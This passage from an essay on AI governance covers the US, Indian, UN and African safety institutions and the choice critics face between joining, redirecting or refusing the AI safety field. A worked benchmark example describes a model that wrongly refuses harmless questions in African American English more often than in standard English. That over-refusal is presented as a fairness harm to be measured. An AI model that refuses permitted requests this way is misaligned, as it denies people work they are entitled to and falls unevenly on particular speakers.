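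The American institute was much smaller, with up to $10 million from Congress for 2024. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The centre continued to work on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, and also had to assess foreign AI systems. In July the administration told the centre's parent agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks.

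The cause was a change of president. The episode also matters for whether critics should try to get discrimination accepted as a safety problem. Calling it one would probably not have protected work on discrimination in Washington in 2025, because the administration objected to the subject itself. Work on weapons continued under the new name because both parties wanted it.

### India, the United Nations and Africa

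India gave safety less prominence when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. One of the summit's seven working groups covered safe and trusted AI, while others covered subjects such as skills, social inclusion and access to computing power. Many critics had asked for these subjects, but India's government had its own reasons for including them. It wanted investment, AI for public services and a leading role among developing countries.

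India's budget is a better guide to its priorities than the summit's programme. In 2024 the government approved about 10,372 crore rupees, or roughly $1.25 billion, for a five-year national AI programme. Computing power got 44% of this, and "safe and trusted AI" got 20.46 crore, or about 0.2%. The first eight projects under that heading covered subjects such as bias, privacy and explanations of AI decisions. A government outside the West had chosen the subjects that ethics researchers prefer, but it gave them very little money.

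Complaints about exclusion had a clearer effect at the United Nations. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI examined seven international initiatives on AI governance and found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of them. It recommended a scientific panel and a global dialogue, and the General Assembly established both in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

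Developing countries could succeed there because each has one vote. But their governments made the demand, and a government's seat does not give the country's content moderators or Indigenous peoples a say. The panel summarises evidence and has no power to fund research or stop a release. It is also not allowed to consider military AI, one of the uses that most worry people in conflict zones.

In August 2025 Segun and colleagues wrote that no African country hosted a dedicated AI safety institute. Universities had begun work, however. That April the University of Cape Town announced an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, with money from Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British government. In the same month African governments met in Kigali and proposed a $60 billion fund for AI in Africa. Segun and colleagues complain that the governments' declaration contained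 little about safety.

African researchers helped create the hub. One of them, Jonathan Shock, also co-wrote the African agenda, as did a member of the Canadian research centre. But the hub depends on foreign aid, and in February 2025 Britain announced that it would cut aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027. An African institute with the same donors could set its own agenda and still lose its staff because of a budget decision in London. The African Union could reduce this risk by having its members pay for the core staff and using foreign grants only for particular projects.

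### Joining the field

The critics disagree about whether to join AI safety, redirect it or refuse to take part. Roytburg and Miller want AI safety and AI ethics researchers to collaborate, because they think institutions separate the two fields more than ideas do. They propose conference tracks and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both fields. They also want the fields to share methods. Safety researchers' tools for looking inside a model could help an auditor find out why it rejects certain job applicants. Ethics researchers know how to involve affected people in design, which could help developers decide what a model's supervisors should reward.

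The best argument for joining safety and ethics research is that safety researchers have money and access to advanced models that ethics researchers lack, while ethics researchers have more experience studying people and systems in use. Someone who cares mainly about harm to Black patients could gain a great deal from better access to the models hospitals buy.

Roytburg and Miller also want shared benchmarks, such as one that requires a model to resist misuse and treat groups fairly at the same time. A simple example shows why the details matter. Model A blocks 99% of attempts to get dangerous help, but it wrongly refuses harmless questions 8 percentage points more often in African American English than in standard English. Model B blocks 95%, with a gap of 1 point. If fairness is 100 minus the gap, A scores 92 and B scores 99. With equal weights, B wins:

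A: 0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × 92 = 95.5

B: 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 99 = 97

If blocking misuse counts for 80% of the score, A wins:

A: 0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 92 = 97.6

B: 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 99 = 95.8

Separate thresholds for security and fairness would stop a developer from making up for unfairness with security. If a model had to block at least 98% of misuse and keep the gap to 2 points or less, both models would fail. Someone would still have to choose the thresholds, and a joint conference does not determine who.

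Silva and Oduro warn about absorbing research on race "on safety's existing terms". Safety researchers could, for instance, treat the refusal gap as just another metric to reduce. They would rewrite some prompts, retrain the model and report success without asking any speakers of African American English whether the model had become more useful to them. That would fit the field's habits, since 94% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's collection relied on automated measurements, compared with 69% of the ethics papers.

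Researchers can join the AI safety field and remain critical of it. Silva did most of her study during a fellowship at Black in AI Safety and Ethics (BASE), which supported the research. She studied the safety field closely and concluded that it fails Black people. Such a fellowship gives researchers time and colleagues without requiring them to adopt an AI lab's research questions. However, one critical paper cannot show how often fellows keep this independence, and those who later need jobs at AI companies may find it harder to stay critical.

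### Redirecting it

Silva and Oduro call for a system of assessment and regulation that is accountable to Black communities, which goes further than a place in the field. A safety institute could move in that direction by letting a panel of patients, content moderators and tenants choose a fifth of its tests, and by promising to publish the results even if a developer objects. The argument for using an existing institute is that it already has laboratories, trained staff and agreements with AI companies, while a new organisation might wait years for pre-release access to a model.

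Redirecting an institute requires persuading people to give up authority, and a later government can reverse the change. The British and American institutes both changed direction within months of an election in one of the two countries. A law that guaranteed the panel's share of the budget and gave its members fixed terms would offer some protection, although a new parliament could repeal it.

Engineers also object that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to act on, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. Critics have their own reason to take this seriously, because a panel that asks only for justice leaves engineers to decide what justice requires. The panel keeps control of the standard if it asks for something specific, such as a refusal gap of no more than 2 points. But it should also be able to conclude that no version of a system is acceptable, or engineers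 will have limited it to choosing numbers.

### Refusing to take part

Some critics would rather stay outside the field or oppose a system altogether. Their best argument is that taking part can protect a bad system, as Chen warned audits can. If a neighbourhood group helps test a police camera, for example, the police can tell the city council that residents were consulted, and the manufacturer gets free advice on how to improve its product.

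Communities sometimes succeed in refusing AI infrastructure. People in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, objected to how much water a planned Google data centre would use. In 2024 an environmental court partly overturned the permit, and Google said it would start again with an air-cooled design. Segun and colleagues think communities in dry African countries may also reject data centres. Researchers can refuse too. Timnit Gebru left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper about the risks of language models, and a year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute with $3.7 million from foundations. She gained the freedom to publish what she liked, but with a far smaller budget than a large AI company has.

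Critics who refuse to work with AI developers usually cannot examine a model before its release, and their refusal does not bind anyone else. San Francisco banned its police from using face recognition in 2019, but officers later got around the ban by asking other police forces to run searches for them. Refusal is weakest against catastrophic misuse. Even if every critic declined to test a model that could help design a pathogen, its release would still endanger people in Nairobi and Santiago.

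Campaigners do not all have to make the same choice. The coalitions that issued the joint statement in Geneva brought proposals to the UN while demanding a moratorium on some uses of AI. AIDS activists in the United States combined protest and participation more fully. In 1988 members of ACT UP blockaded the Food and Drug Administration to demand faster access to drugs. Some of them then learned enough science to win seats on the committees that planned drug trials. Others feared that officials were co-opting these members, and in 1992 some of those who worked most closely with scientists left to form their own organisation.

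AIDS activists campaigned to change the government's definition of AIDS, which was based mainly on illnesses seen in men. Women who were dying of HIV-related cervical cancer often did not count as having AIDS and struggled to get disability benefits. Activists protested and sued, and officials widened the definition in 1993. The activists had leverage because scientists needed people with HIV to volunteer for trials. Critics of AI have similar leverage where a company needs their labour, their data or their government's contract, and much less where it needs nothing from them.
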